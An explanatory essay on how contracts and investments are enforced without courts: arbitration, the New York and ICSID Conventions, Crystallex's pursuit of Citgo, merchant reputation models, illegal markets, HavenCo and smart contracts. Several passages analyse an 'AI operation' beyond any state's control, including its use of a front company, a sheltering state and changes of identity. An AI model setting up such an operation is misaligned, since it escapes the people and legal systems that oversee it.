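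The type of contract is a better explanation. Nyarko's collection includes loans, mergers, leases and employment contracts, and arbitration rates differ considerably among them. Joint ventures had the highest rate, at 44%. Suppose supply contracts made up a tenth of his international contracts and 55% of them chose arbitration. The overall rate would still be 25% if the other nine tenths averaged about 22%. The supply contracts were also unusual because nearly half came from the pharmaceutical industry.

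Two earlier studies of SEC filings disagreed almost as much. One found arbitration clauses in 20% of 272 international contracts, and the other in 61% of 136. Small samples and different mixes of contracts could easily produce such a gap, and a single rate for all international business probably means little.

Nyarko compared contracts by the quality of the courts in the foreign party's country, using the World Bank's rule-of-law scores and a separate measure of judicial independence. American companies were more likely to choose arbitration when the other party came from a country with weak courts. Arbitration clauses were more likely than court clauses only in roughly the bottom 13% by court quality. He argues that companies treat arbitration as a second-best option for when a foreign court might not enforce an American judgment.

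Nyarko tested whether American companies impose their own courts on foreign partners. If they did, he reasoned, they could reuse the same wording in every deal, so their clauses would resemble one another more than foreign companies' clauses do. He found no meaningful difference, but the test is indirect because law firms on both sides may draw on the same forms.

Arbitration is still a large business. Farrer & Co's *Arbitration Trends and insights 2026* (2026) reports that the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) registered 841 new cases in 2024 and had cases worth $354 billion pending at the end of the year. The London Maritime Arbitrators Association recorded 1,733 references, its term for requests for arbitration. Such totals may rise only because trade has grown, and they don't measure how many losing parties paid.

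### Why losing parties pay

Defenders of arbitration's independence point out that most losing parties appear to pay without a court order. In a 2008 survey of company lawyers by Queen Mary University of London, 84% said that the losing party had complied voluntarily in more than 76% of their cases. These answers imply an average compliance rate of at least about 64% per respondent (84% of 76%), though the true figure could be much higher. The respondents were companies that used arbitration and chose to answer, so the survey may miss firms that gave up on it after bad experiences.

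If the survey is roughly right, courts are a last resort, used for only a minority of awards. Losing firms may pay awards for the same reasons Macaulay's manufacturers kept their bargains, such as future orders and their reputation in the trade. A company that agreed to the tribunal may also find it harder to call the award unfair than a foreign judge's ruling.

The reply is that losing parties pay because they expect a court to make them, which fits Pistor's point about the threat of force. Suppose the foundry's lawyers think Calder has a 90% chance of collecting its $3 million in Korea, plus $300,000 in interest and costs. Fighting would also cost the foundry $200,000 in legal fees. The expected cost of resisting is then 90% of $3.3 million plus $200,000, or $3.17 million, which is more than the $3 million it would pay by complying.

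If Calder's chance of collecting falls to 50%, resisting costs the foundry only $1.85 million on average. Refusing saves it $1.15 million, so it will pay only if its reputation and future orders are worth more than that. If no court could reach the foundry's assets, its reputation and future orders would have to be worth the full $3 million. The same would always be true of an AI operation outside every court's reach. A survey would record payment in any of these cases as voluntary, although at the original, higher chance of collecting, the foundry would pay even if it cared nothing for its reputation.

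Nyarko's results lend some support to this reply. If companies trusted reputation to make the other side pay, they would have less reason to switch to arbitration when foreign courts might not enforce a judgment. A careful seller may also demand cash in advance from a buyer whose assets it could never reach. Disputes over unpaid bills would then come mostly from deals in which the seller thought enforcement was possible, so a high payment rate would be weak evidence of what happens when it isn't.

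However, the New York Convention may contribute less to the enforcement of awards than is usually assumed. Nyarko notes that courts might enforce private awards fairly readily even without a treaty, because doing so intrudes less on a state's sovereignty than enforcing a foreign court's judgment. The states that joined may also have been those that already favored arbitration. Membership doesn't guarantee enforcement either. In the same 2008 survey, respondents described many developing countries as hostile to foreign awards.

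### Russia since 2022

Russia joined the New York Convention in 1960 and is still a member. In 2020 it passed a law giving its courts exclusive jurisdiction over certain disputes involving sanctioned Russian parties or arising from foreign sanctions. Felce explains in *Key takeaways from the Supreme Court's decision in UniCredit v RusChemAlliance* that Russian courts can take such cases even when the parties have agreed on another forum. They can also issue anti-suit injunctions, which order a party to stop proceedings elsewhere. The law became far more important after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and Western governments greatly expanded their sanctions.

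RusChemAlliance, a Russian company, hired two German companies in 2021 to build gas processing plants in Russia and paid them about €2 billion in advance. Banks issued bonds guaranteeing the builders' obligations. The UK Supreme Court's *UniCredit Bank GmbH (Respondent) v RusChemAlliance LLC (Appellant)* (2024) records that the bonds issued by UniCredit, a German bank, were governed by English law and required disputes to be arbitrated in Paris. After the builders stopped work because of sanctions, RusChemAlliance demanded payment under the bonds. UniCredit refused, saying that European sanctions prohibited it from paying, and RusChemAlliance sued in Russia.

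UniCredit asked the English courts to stop the Russian lawsuit. The arbitration was seated in Paris, but French courts do not issue anti-suit injunctions. The arbitrators could have told RusChemAlliance to respect the arbitration clause, but could not have punished it for disobeying. The English Court of Appeal ordered RusChemAlliance to drop the Russian case, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order in April 2024. According to Watson Farley & Williams, a law firm, an English court had never before granted a final injunction of this kind for an arbitration seated outside England and Wales.

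After UniCredit won the English injunction, a Russian court ordered it to have the injunction lifted or pay €250 million. UniCredit had assets in Russia, according to the UK Supreme Court's case summary, so it had good reason to take the threat seriously. In February 2025 it asked the Court of Appeal to lift the injunction, and the court did so.

Each side had a court order in its favor, and which order mattered depended on where the parties held assets. RusChemAlliance apparently had less to fear from an English judge than UniCredit had from a Russian one. The Paris arbitration clause could not protect the bank's Russian assets from Russian courts. This weakens the claim that arbitration frees firms from national courts, at least when one party has property in a state whose courts insist on hearing the case. A creditor with an award against a Russian company can still look for assets in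 the 171 other members of the New York Convention, but a company that keeps all its assets in Russia may be out of reach.

The next bank may also find it harder to sue in England. The English courts had jurisdiction in UniCredit's case because the Supreme Court held that English law governed the arbitration clause as well as the bonds. The Arbitration Act 2025 changed this rule from August 1, 2025, and the law of the seat now governs an arbitration clause unless the parties expressly choose a law for the clause itself (Leese and Md Farid 2025, *Spotlight on the Governing Law of Arbitration Contracts from England and Wales*). A clause like UniCredit's would therefore normally fall under French law, and a bank would need another basis for suing in England.

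Disputes involving Russia are a less useful test of whether losing parties pay awards voluntarily. Sanctions can make payment illegal as well as hard to enforce, so a company that refuses to pay may be obeying its own government. In addition, the UniCredit case concerned who would hear the dispute, not an award that one side had ignored.

### Payment records that would settle the question

An arbitral institution could estimate the missing payment rate by asking every winner, a year after the award, how much money had arrived and how long it took. Court files can't supply that rate because they contain mainly the cases in which someone resisted. The institution would also need to ask about discounts. If the foundry persuades Calder to accept $2 million because enforcement in Korea would be slow, the institution might otherwise count that as voluntary payment, even though weak enforcement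 cost Calder $1 million.

Researchers would then have to compare losing parties who faced different risks of enforcement but were otherwise alike. Ethiopia may offer such a comparison, because it joined the New York Convention on August 24, 2020, and *Contracting States* shows that it applies the treaty only to arbitration agreements made after that date. Two Ethiopian companies might lose similar arbitrations abroad in the same month of 2024, one under a contract from July 2020 and the other under a contract from September 2020. Only the second company's opponent could rely on the treaty in Ethiopia, although the first company's opponent might still be able to rely on Ethiopia's own law.

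If both groups of companies paid at about the same rate, the treaty would affect payment less than most lawyers assume. If companies with the older contracts paid much less often, "voluntary" payment would be due in good part to the threat of enforcement. Ethiopia alone would provide few cases, but Malawi set a similar condition when it joined in 2021, and researchers could combine the two. The best evidence that arbitration frees firms from national courts would be a high payment rate among losing parties whose assets were all in places where no court would enforce the award.

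## Who can use an investment treaty

If the host state takes Calder's factory, an investment treaty may spare the company from relying on that state's courts. An investor must meet several conditions to use such a treaty.

### What a treaty promises

Most investment treaties forbid a state from expropriating a foreign investor's property unless it acts for a public purpose, does not discriminate and pays compensation. They also require "fair and equitable treatment", which a state may breach by, for example, breaking a specific assurance that the investor relied on. If the host state takes Calder's factory, worth $100 million, and pays only $10 million, Calder can claim the other $90 million. If the state instead closes the factory under a genuine pollution law that applies to everyone, Calder will probably lose.

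Many claims go to ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration center in Washington, which operates under a 1965 treaty called the ICSID Convention. An ICSID award is formally stronger than Calder's London award against the foundry. Courts in every member state must treat the sum awarded as a final judgment of their own courts, and they can't refuse enforcement on the grounds listed in the New York Convention. The losing state normally has to persuade an ICSID committee to annul the award to escape it. But the ICSID Convention leaves each country's law on state immunity in place, and that law usually protects embassies, warships and central bank reserves from seizure.

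*Update on investor–State arbitrations* (2026), from the United Nations trade and development body UNCTAD, counts 1,463 known treaty cases up to the end of 2025, at least 56 of them filed that year. UNCTAD notes that the true number is probably higher because some arbitrations are confidential. ICSID had registered 1,118 cases by June 30, 2026. This total overlaps with UNCTAD's but also includes claims based on contracts and national laws.

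Investors did badly at ICSID in the year to June 2026. According to HSF Kramer's *ICSID Caseload Statistics 2026* (2026), 37% of the arbitrations that ended were settled or otherwise discontinued. Tribunals upheld all or part of the investor's claim in 37% of the cases they decided, down from 57% a year earlier, and awarded no damages in 70%. The no-damages rate over ICSID's whole history is 55%, but so few cases end each year that the change may be due to chance. Even when tribunals have awarded damages, about two thirds of the awards have been for less than half the sum claimed.

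Tribunals declined jurisdiction in 18% of the cases they decided that year, so those investors lost without a ruling on whether the state had treated them badly.

### The older route through one's own government

Before these treaties became common, an investor who failed to get redress in the local courts had one main option, which was to ask its own government to take up the claim, a practice called diplomatic protection. Because the claim legally belonged to the government, the government could refuse to pursue it, settle for less or drop it for political reasons.

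*Barcelona Traction* (1970) shows how this could leave investors with nothing. The company supplied electricity in Catalonia but had its charter and registered office in Canada. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, and it lost its Spanish business. Canada protested for some years and then stopped. Belgium, which said that Belgians owned about 88% of the shares, sued Spain at the International Court of Justice. The court rejected the claim by 15 votes to one. It held that Spain's alleged wrong was against the company and that the right to claim for the company belonged to Canada.

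Modern investment treaties usually count shares as an investment, so a foreign shareholder can bring a claim in its own name without any government's permission.

### The conditions for a claim

Article 25 of the ICSID Convention covers a legal dispute between a member state and a national of another member state if the dispute arises directly out of an investment and both sides have consented in writing. The investment treaty usually adds its own conditions, and Calder must satisfy both the Convention and the treaty.

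To meet the nationality condition, a person must be a national of another member state and not also of the host state. A company must have the nationality of another member state at the time the parties consent. Calder may well own its factory through a subsidiary registered in the host state, which would normally count as a local company. The ICSID Convention allows such a subsidiary to claim if the parties agreed to treat it as foreign because foreigners control it.

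The ICSID Convention does not define an investment. Many tribunals follow *Salini v. Morocco* (2001), a claim by two Italian builders over a motorway contract. These tribunals look for a contribution of money or other assets, a certain duration and some risk. Some also ask whether the project helps the host state's development. Calder's factory would easily qualify as an investment, but a single shipment of pumps almost certainly would not.

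Many treaties protect only investments that comply with the host state's law. Fraport, a German airport operator, invested in a terminal at Manila's airport and signed secret shareholder agreements that gave it more say over management than Philippine law allowed foreigners. In 2007 a tribunal refused to hear its claim because of those agreements. An ICSID committee annulled the decision because the procedure had been unfair, but a second tribunal reached the same result in 2014.

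Finally, the host state must consent to arbitration. It generally does so in advance, through an offer in the treaty to all qualifying investors, and Calder accepts the offer by filing its claim. According to HSF Kramer, 62% of the cases ICSID registered in the year to June 2026 relied on a treaty between two states, 24% on some other treaty, 8% on a contract with the investor, and 6% on the host state's own investment law.

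### Nationality by registration

Since many treaties treat a company as a national of the state that registered it, investors can gain a treaty's protection by choosing where to incorporate. Tokios Tokelės, a publisher registered in Lithuania, sued Ukraine under the treaty between the two countries, although Ukrainians owned 99% of its shares. In 2004 a majority of the tribunal let the claim proceed because the treaty required only that the company be established under Lithuanian law. The tribunal's president dissented, arguing that ICSID was not meant for disputes between a state and its own citizens.

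States can draft treaties to cover fewer companies. Some treaties require a company to have its seat or real business in the state whose nationality it claims, much as German courts once did with Überseering. Others contain a denial-of-benefits clause, which lets a state refuse protection to a company that has no substantial business in its claimed home state and is owned by people from outside that state.

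The timing of a corporate restructuring also matters. ExxonMobil placed its Venezuelan oil projects under a Dutch holding company in 2005 and 2006, and Venezuela nationalized them in 2007. A tribunal decided in 2010 that restructuring to gain protection against future disputes was legitimate, and it let the Dutch company bring a claim over the nationalization. It refused to hear disputes about royalties and taxes that had begun before the restructuring.

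Philip Morris, the tobacco company, restructured too late to use an investment treaty against Australia. Australia announced in April 2010 that it would ban branding on cigarette packs. Early in 2011 the group transferred its Australian business to Philip Morris Asia, a Hong Kong company, which could use a 1993 treaty between Hong Kong and Australia. Philip Morris Asia served its notice of arbitration on November 21, 2011, the day Parliament passed the law. In December 2015 the tribunal refused to hear the claim. According to the summary of the award in Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris Asia v. Australia*, the main and perhaps only purpose of the restructuring was to obtain treaty protection for a claim against the packaging law. IISD, a research institute, reports that the tribunal called this an abuse of rights because the group could already foresee the dispute.

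The Hong Kong company was real and validly registered, and it owned the shares. A firm can therefore choose its nationality quite freely, but it has to choose before it can foresee a dispute.

### Crystallex and the sale of Citgo

An investor that wins a claim may still have trouble collecting the money. In 2002 Crystallex, a Canadian mining company, acquired the right to mine gold at Las Cristinas in Venezuela for 20 years, and spent hundreds of millions of dollars there. Venezuela seized the works in 2011 without compensation. Crystallex brought a claim under the treaty between Canada and Venezuela, and in 2016 a tribunal awarded it $1.202 billion plus interest. Canada had not joined the ICSID Convention when the case began, so ICSID administered the case under separate rules, and Crystallex needed a court to confirm the award under the New York Convention.

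A federal court in Washington gave Crystallex a judgment for about $1.4 billion in 2017. According to Justia's *Crystallex International Corp v. Bolivarian Republic of Venezuela* (2019), Crystallex could not find any commercial assets in the United States that Venezuela held directly and Crystallex could lawfully seize. But Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, owned PDV Holding, the Delaware parent of Citgo, an American oil refiner with about 4,000 gas stations.

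Entity shielding would normally have protected those shares, because PDVSA is a separate legal person and the debtor was its owner, Venezuela. In 2018 the US District Court for the District of Delaware found that Venezuela controlled PDVSA so closely that the two were "alter egos", and allowed Crystallex to seize the shares to pay Venezuela's debt. The appeals court upheld that finding in 2019. *Crystallex International Corp. v. Bolivarian Republic of Venezuela* (2025), a later decision of the district court, recounts that PDVSA's presidents usually sat in the cabinet and that Venezuelan law required the company to pay for government programs. The Delaware charter also mattered because Delaware law treats shares in its corporations as located in Delaware wherever the owner is, so Crystallex did not need help from a court in Caracas.

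Venezuela paid part of the debt under a 2018 settlement and then stopped. Other creditors followed Crystallex to court in Delaware. McKee (2024), an appeals judge, recorded that one of them, the oil company ConocoPhillips, had a 2019 ICSID award of more than $8.5 billion that Venezuela had refused to pay. The creditors were owed more than $20 billion in total. In 2021 the court appointed a lawyer to organize an auction of the PDV Holding shares.

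On November 25, 2025, Judge Leonard Stark approved a $5.89 billion bid from Amber Energy, an affiliate of the hedge fund Elliott. The bid would cover less than 30% of what the creditors were owed, and those with the lowest priority would probably get nothing. Gold Reserve, a mining company and one of the creditors, had offered a higher headline price. But PDVSA had pledged 50.1% of Citgo's immediate parent to bondholders, and only Amber had reached a deal with most of them.

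The sale had not closed by the start of December 2026. It requires a US Treasury license under US sanctions on Venezuela, and Steptoe's *Crystallex Saga Continues* (2026) reports that the US government has repeatedly declined to tell the courts its position. An appeals court heard challenges to the sale in October, after a delay of several months. American forces had removed Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, and the new government had replaced most of the lawyers representing the country. Another appeals court upheld the bonds on October 27, which supports Stark's decision to take the bondholders seriously. Amber's deal with the bondholders will end if the sale does not close by April 2027.

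On November 30, Gold Reserve asked the Delaware court to cancel the sale and reopen the auction (Mann, 2026, *Miner Asks US Court to Reopen Citgo Auction*). Its new bid is $12.13 billion, about twice Amber's. Stark had valued the shares at less than $10 billion, but Citgo's profit for the third quarter alone was $2.2 billion, according to Boursorama's *Gold Reserve demande à un tribunal américain de rouvrir la vente* (2026). A new auction might pay more creditors, but it would make Crystallex, which lost the mine 15 years earlier, wait longer.

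The treaty gave Crystallex a claim that Venezuela's courts could not block. To collect, however, Crystallex has needed American judges, Delaware company law and a decision from the US Treasury. It was also lucky that Venezuela owned a large American business. An investor with the same award against a state whose only foreign property was its embassies would have had very little to seize.

### States that refuse to pay or leave

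Rich states resist awards too. Spain has fought several over its cuts to renewable-energy subsidies. The European Union's highest court held in 2018 that an arbitration clause in a treaty between two member states was incompatible with EU law, and it later extended this reasoning to the Energy Charter Treaty, the basis for many of the claims against Spain. In 2025 the European Commission decided that paying one of the Spanish awards would be illegal state aid. English courts have continued to register ICSID awards against Spain. Farrer & Co expects courts inside the EU to block such awards and advises investors to look for receptive courts elsewhere.

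Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela withdrew from the ICSID Convention between 2007 and 2012, though Ecuador rejoined in 2021. Withdrawal does not cancel a state's consent to arbitration once an investor has accepted it, and many investment treaties protect existing investments for ten years or more after the treaty ends. Venezuela's withdrawal came too late to affect Crystallex, which had filed its claim the year before. In December 2024, members of the Energy Charter Treaty agreed to bar claims by EU investors against EU states.

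### Whether treaties change investment

States signed these treaties largely to attract foreign investment, and researchers disagree about whether they worked. Mary Hallward-Driemeier (2003), in *Do Bilateral Investment Treaties Attract Foreign Direct Investment?*, examined two decades of investment from rich countries in developing ones and found little evidence that treaties had increased it. Eric Neumayer and Laura Spess (2005) found that developing countries that signed more treaties with rich countries received more investment. The treaties may not have caused this, because a government that signs them may also be opening its economy in other ways, and it may choose partners whose firms were already planning to invest.

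The broadest review is *Does Investor Protection Increase Foreign Direct Investment?* (2021), by Josef Brada, Zdenek Drabek and Ichiro Iwasaki. It combined 2,107 estimates from 74 studies and found that the average effect on foreign investment was close to zero. Brazil's experience fits this result, since the country signed 14 investment treaties in the 1990s, ratified none and still attracted a great deal of foreign investment.

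Firms like Calder can therefore build factories abroad without a treaty. They may rely on local courts, buy insurance against expropriation or demand a higher return for the risk. A treaty may still be very valuable to the few investors whose property a state takes, even if it hardly affects where most firms invest. Losing treaty protection would probably change Calder's ordinary business less than losing any other legal service it uses.

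### An operation with no nationality, and its front

An AI operation with no legal person could not bring an ICSID claim. Article 25 admits people and legal persons with the nationality of a member state, and the operation would be neither. The host state could not fix this by agreeing to ICSID arbitration in a contract, because consent does not replace the nationality condition. The operation could not rely on diplomatic protection either, since no government could claim it as a national. It would also struggle to show that it had made an investment, because local law would treat someone else as the owner of its land and servers.

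A company acting as a front for an AI operation would be in a much better position than the operation itself. If the company was validly registered in a treaty state, a tribunal that followed the *Tokios Tokelės* majority might not ask who owned or controlled it. A denial-of-benefits clause might not help the host state either. These clauses typically apply when nationals of a third state or of the host state own or control the company, and an AI operation is not a national of any state. Governments could close this gap by rewording their treaties.

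The front's claim could fail for other reasons. If the host state requires foreign companies to disclose who really controls them and the front names only its human shareholder, the state could argue, as the Philippines did against Fraport, that the investment was unlawful from the start. If someone set up the front after the government announced a ban on such operations, *Philip Morris Asia* would be a serious obstacle. ICSID's rules also require parties to disclose outside funding, so payments from the operation to the front's lawyers could raise questions about who was really suing.

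If the front won, it would own the money, and the operation could not sue it for a share. The alter ego finding in *Crystallex* would not help, because it let a creditor reach a controlled company's assets but did not transfer the company's rights to its controller.

A state that sheltered the operation might register it as a company and claim that its investment treaties covered it. The other treaty states could dispute this, and a tribunal would have to decide whether the treaty's definition of a company included the operation. The sheltering state could also pursue the operation's claim itself through diplomatic protection, if the other states accepted that the operation was its national. The state would then control the claim and could abandon it, as Canada did with Barcelona Traction's claim.

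## Whether trade can grow large without courts

An AI operation with no charter, court or treaty to rely on could still trade with people who keep their word for reasons other than legal enforcement. The Wisconsin manufacturers Macaulay studied mostly traded this way, although they could also have gone to court. How large such trade can grow depends on how much a trader could gain by cheating and how much future business the trader would lose as a result.

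### The value of the next deal

Suppose the Korean foundry earns a profit of v on each honest order from Calder. On any one order, it could gain an extra g by taking an advance payment and sending scrap, but Calder would then never buy from it again. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the foundry gives to the next deal compared with this one. This weight is lower if the foundry needs money now or doubts that there will be a next deal.

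The next order is worth d × v to the foundry today, the one after that d² × v, and so on. These add up to v × d/(1 − d), so the foundry stays honest if

g ≤ v × d/(1 − d).

If v is 10 and g is 50, d must be at least 0.83. If g is 500, d must be at least 0.98. Ignoring interest, the foundry in the second case must believe there is no more than about a 2% chance that the relationship will end after each order.

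Deals are a problem when they are unusually large for the two parties. Size alone doesn't matter, because the condition stays the same if g and v both grow tenfold. If the foundry normally makes $100,000 on an order and d is 0.95, its future trade with Calder is worth $1.9 million. Calder could trust it with a $1 million advance, but a $3 million advance would be worth stealing. The buyer and seller of an office tower may never deal with each other again, so d is close to zero.

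New partners are risky because Calder can't observe d. A foundry about to close has no future business to protect, and it may look just like one that expects to last for decades. Traders often deal with this by starting with small orders and increasing them slowly, which limits their losses but also their growth.

A cheat who can come back under a new name has even less to lose. If v is 10 and d is 0.98, a cheat who loses a customer for good loses 490. If the cheat can win the same trust under a new name after missing three deals, the loss is only about 29. An AI operation that could easily change its identity would be in this position.

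### Merchants who share information

The foundry has more to lose if its other customers hear about the scrap. Suppose 20 pump makers each place one order a year, and the foundry earns a profit of 10 on each order and values each year's profit at 0.9 times the same profit a year earlier. One customer's future orders are then worth 90 to the foundry, and all 20 customers' future orders are worth 1,800. If all 20 would stop ordering after the foundry cheated any one of them, each can trust it with a deal about 20 times as large as if only the cheated customer would leave.

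In *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, Greif (1993) argues that the Maghribi traders, a group of Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean, relied on a boycott of this kind. They sold goods in distant ports through agents they could not watch. According to Greif, they formed a coalition whose members shared news about agents and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member.

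Greif argues that even a merchant whom the agent had never cheated has reason not to hire him, because a known cheat needs higher pay to stay honest. Merchants sometimes part with good agents for ordinary reasons, and a trusted agent can then expect another member to hire him. A known cheat can't expect that, so he has less to lose by cheating again.

Edwards and Ogilvie reject this history in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*. They argue that none of the examples cited shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used the formal legal system to enforce agreements with their agents. Greif defended his account against them in *Contract enforcement and institutions among the Maghribi Traders*. Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders had a network of trusted associates who helped to enforce contracts informally. But if the traders could also go to court,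 their success doesn't show how far reputation alone can support trade.

Sharing information also gets harder as a group grows. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) model a community in which any two traders may meet only once. Each earns 1 from an honest deal. A trader who cheats an honest partner gains *a*, and the partner loses *b*. If both cheat, neither gets anything. The next honest trader who meets the cheat is supposed to cheat him, and the cheat has to accept this before others will treat him as honest again.

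The punishment leaves the cheat 1 + b worse off, because he loses b on a deal that would normally have earned him 1. He therefore gains nothing overall by cheating if the extra gain, a − 1, is at most d × (1 + b). The cheat must also be willing to take his punishment. If he resists, he avoids losing b now but faces the same punishment in the next deal, so b must also be at most d × (1 + b). If a is 3 and b is 1.5, the first condition requires d to be at least 0.8 and the second requires at least 0.6, so the arrangement holds if d is 0.8 or more.

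All of this assumes that traders know who has cheated. Milgrom and his co-authors therefore add a private judge, borrowed from the law merchant, the commercial customs of medieval Europe, and from the trade fairs of Champagne. Before a deal, a trader pays the judge to find out whether the other side has an unpaid judgment. Only traders who have asked can later bring a complaint. The judge can't force a loser to pay, but he reports the unpaid judgment to anyone who later asks about that trader. Each trader can consult one judge instead of keeping track of everyone, and the fees give the judge an income even when there are no disputes.

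The arrangement works only if trade is profitable and frequent enough to justify the cost of asking questions, proving a case and paying judgments. A corrupt judge could also threaten to ruin honest traders' reputations unless they paid him. Milgrom and colleagues show that the system can survive some such threats, but they do not try to cover every form of bribery.

The historical evidence for private judges is also disputed. Masten and Prufer (2014) summarize the usual account, in which the law merchant arose spontaneously and merchants chose judges who knew their trade. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs, and that the fairs rose and declined with the policies of the public authorities. Milgrom and his co-authors themselves suggest that the local lord could appoint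 the judges, register transactions and tax them. The fairs are therefore doubtful evidence that a judge without police supported trade, though the model explains how one could.

Modern diamond dealers are better documented. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992) describes how they settle disputes inside their own trading clubs. Members of New York's Diamond Dealers Club agree to arbitrate, and the club can suspend or expel a member who ignores an award and tell other diamond exchanges around the world. Many dealers also belong to the same religious communities, so a cheat may lose friends as well as customers. Courts would be a poor substitute, because a dishonest buyer can easily carry a fortune in diamonds out of the country. But New York courts will enforce the club's awards, and the dealers can call the police if someone robs them.

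Bernstein's later study of the cotton industry describes a private legal system that has lasted since the mid-1800s, through years of extreme price swings. Its tribunals work quickly and cheaply and explain their decisions in writing, and losing parties generally pay promptly. Like the diamond clubs, it covers a trade whose members know the rules and would lose a lot by leaving. Newcomers with no history, sponsor or fixed name would have trouble joining either group.

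### Firms that can't use the courts

Drug dealers and illegal bookmakers more closely resemble an AI operation beyond state control, because courts won't enforce their contracts and the police may seize their property. *The Organization of Illegal Markets*, written by the economist Peter Reuter for the National Institute of Justice in 1985, analyzes such businesses. In an earlier study of bookmaking, loansharking and illegal lotteries in New York in the mid-1970s, Reuter and Jonathan Rubinstein found many small, short-lived businesses instead of the Mafia monopolies officials described. One group of sports bookmakers tried to fix prices but failed because it couldn't identify and coerce all its competitors.

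Reuter argues that illegality makes businesses smaller, and that the lack of outside credit may be the most important reason. A bank that lends to an airline can inspect audited accounts and take the planes if the airline defaults. No reputable auditor will check an illegal bookmaker's accounts. A lender also can't count on a court to recover collateral from an illegal business, so it has to hold the asset itself, where the borrower can't use it. The loan is in effect to the owner rather than the business, so it may go unpaid if he dies or goes to prison. Lenders also can't tell careful borrowers from reckless ones. If they charge everyone a high rate, the careful ones stop borrowing, and the rate has to rise further.

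An illegal business that can't borrow has to grow from its profits. This seriously constrains an illegal lottery, which needs a large cash reserve in case many customers win at once. It matters much less to a heroin importer, who may double his capital with each successful shipment. Reuter therefore doesn't claim that every illegal business is small.

Employees limit growth too, because any of them can inform on the owner to get a lighter sentence. Owners therefore keep work groups small, hire relatives or pay extra for loyalty. Customers usually stay with the individual agent they know, so someone who buys the business can't be sure of keeping them. Violence doesn't solve these problems, because it is expensive and a violent reputation attracts the police.

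Reuter notes that diamond wholesalers make verbal deals worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the lack of a formal contract can't be the whole explanation. Diamond dealers can at least own property openly and show a bank their accounts. An AI operation might avoid some of the problems of employing people, who retire and may inform on colleagues to avoid prison. It would still have to persuade a lender that its accounts were accurate and that its collateral would be available after a default.

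Many small firms can supply a very large market, so large illegal markets do not refute Reuter. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, estimated that Americans spent nearly $150 billion on cannabis, cocaine, heroin and methamphetamine in 2016. Hydra, an online drug market that mainly served Russia, took in about $5.2 billion in cryptocurrency before German police seized its servers in 2022, according to the US Justice Department. It had more than 19,000 seller accounts, which averaged about $270,000 each over more than six years.

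The Sinaloa cartel is a harder case because it grew very large without enforceable contracts. In 2019 an American court ordered one of its leaders, Joaquín Guzmán, to forfeit $12.6 billion in drug proceeds. But the cartel had the high profits per shipment that Reuter thought could replace credit, and it bribed officials and used violence on a far larger scale than the New York bookmakers did. Its size therefore doesn't show that a business without those advantages could do the same.

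Hydra also provided some of what courts provide. It held each buyer's payment in escrow until the buyer confirmed delivery, and its staff settled disputes. But buyers and sellers then have to trust the escrow holder. Suppose a market earns $40,000 a week in commission and holds $2 million of its customers' money. If its operators expect a 3% chance of arrest each week, d is 0.97 and their future commissions are worth about $1.3 million. They would gain more by taking the $2 million and disappearing. In 2015 the operators of Evolution, another online drug market, vanished with about $12 million of their customers' bitcoin.

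### HavenCo's agreement with Sealand

HavenCo was a lawful business that sought a place without restrictive laws. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) describes how American entrepreneurs set up the company in 2000 on a wartime antiaircraft platform seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, had occupied the platform in the 1960s and declared it the Principality of Sealand. HavenCo planned to store data there that other countries prohibited. Its founders thought its revenue could reach $65 million by the end of the third year.

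The only risk they saw from Sealand's ruling family was that it might break their contract, and they thought this unlikely. They wrote in the business plan, "once we will have taken occupation of his island, we will control Sealand".

The business did badly from the start. HavenCo had about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. The company that supplied its main internet link went bankrupt, and the backup satellite link was about as fast as a good home connection. HavenCo had agreed to pay Sealand large sums on a fixed schedule but fell behind. For a while Roy's son Michael, who ran Sealand by then, informally let HavenCo pay later.

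In 2002 a Malaysian businessman wanted to stream films from the platform, and the family refused because it feared pressure from the United States and Britain. Ryan Lackey, the founder who was running HavenCo, decided to leave. That November he and the family agreed that Sealand would take over the company, begin repaying its debts and issue the shares its investors had never received. Lackey could keep selling its services, and he handed over control of the servers. By his account, Sealand broke the agreement within days, shut him out and kept his personal computers. He said it owed him $220,000. Michael Bates disputes this and says that he too put a great deal of time and effort into HavenCo and got almost nothing back.

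No independent court could decide who was right. Under a Sealand constitution, a tribunal could give an opinion, but the ruler made the final decision. Lackey thought about suing elsewhere, but to win he would probably have had to persuade a foreign court that Sealand was not a sovereign state. HavenCo's customers were paying for that supposed sovereignty, because a court that could make Sealand repay Lackey could also make it hand over their data.

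Grimmelmann concludes that HavenCo failed because it had too little law, not too much. That may overstate the role of law, since a company with ten customers and an unreliable connection might have failed in London too. But HavenCo's poor business probably made Sealand more likely to break their agreement. In the formula, v was small because Sealand could expect little future income from a tenant that barely covered its running costs. Sealand also had no other large tenants who might leave if they saw it treat HavenCo badly. An AI operation would face the same danger in a host state whose courts couldn't overrule the government.

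### What escrow and smart contracts can enforce

HavenCo had to trust whoever controlled the platform, and Evolution's customers had to trust whoever held their money. A smart contract can remove some of this need for trust. It is a program, stored on a blockchain, that moves digital assets when certain conditions are met. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in agreement with one another.

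Suppose Calder buys a licensed design file for $1 million. It locks the money in a smart contract, which pays the seller upon delivery of a file matching a digital fingerprint that both sides approved. Neither side has to go first, and no intermediary can steal the money. The contract makes cheating less profitable by reducing g, so the deal can work even if v and d are small and the two sides are strangers.

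A trader can also lock up a deposit that it loses if it cheats. If its future business is worth 90 and it could gain 500 by cheating, the deposit must be at least 410. The trader can't use that money during the deal, so if the deal takes a year and the money could have earned 8% elsewhere, the deposit costs the trader about 33, more than three times its profit of 10 on the deal.

The program also needs a way to detect cheating. It can check a payment or a file on its own, but someone has to report whether a casting has cracked, and the reporter may be wrong, biased or corrupt. Calder and the foundry could require approval from at least two of Calder, the foundry and an arbitrator before the program releases the money. The arbitrator couldn't steal the money alone but could still side dishonestly with one of them.

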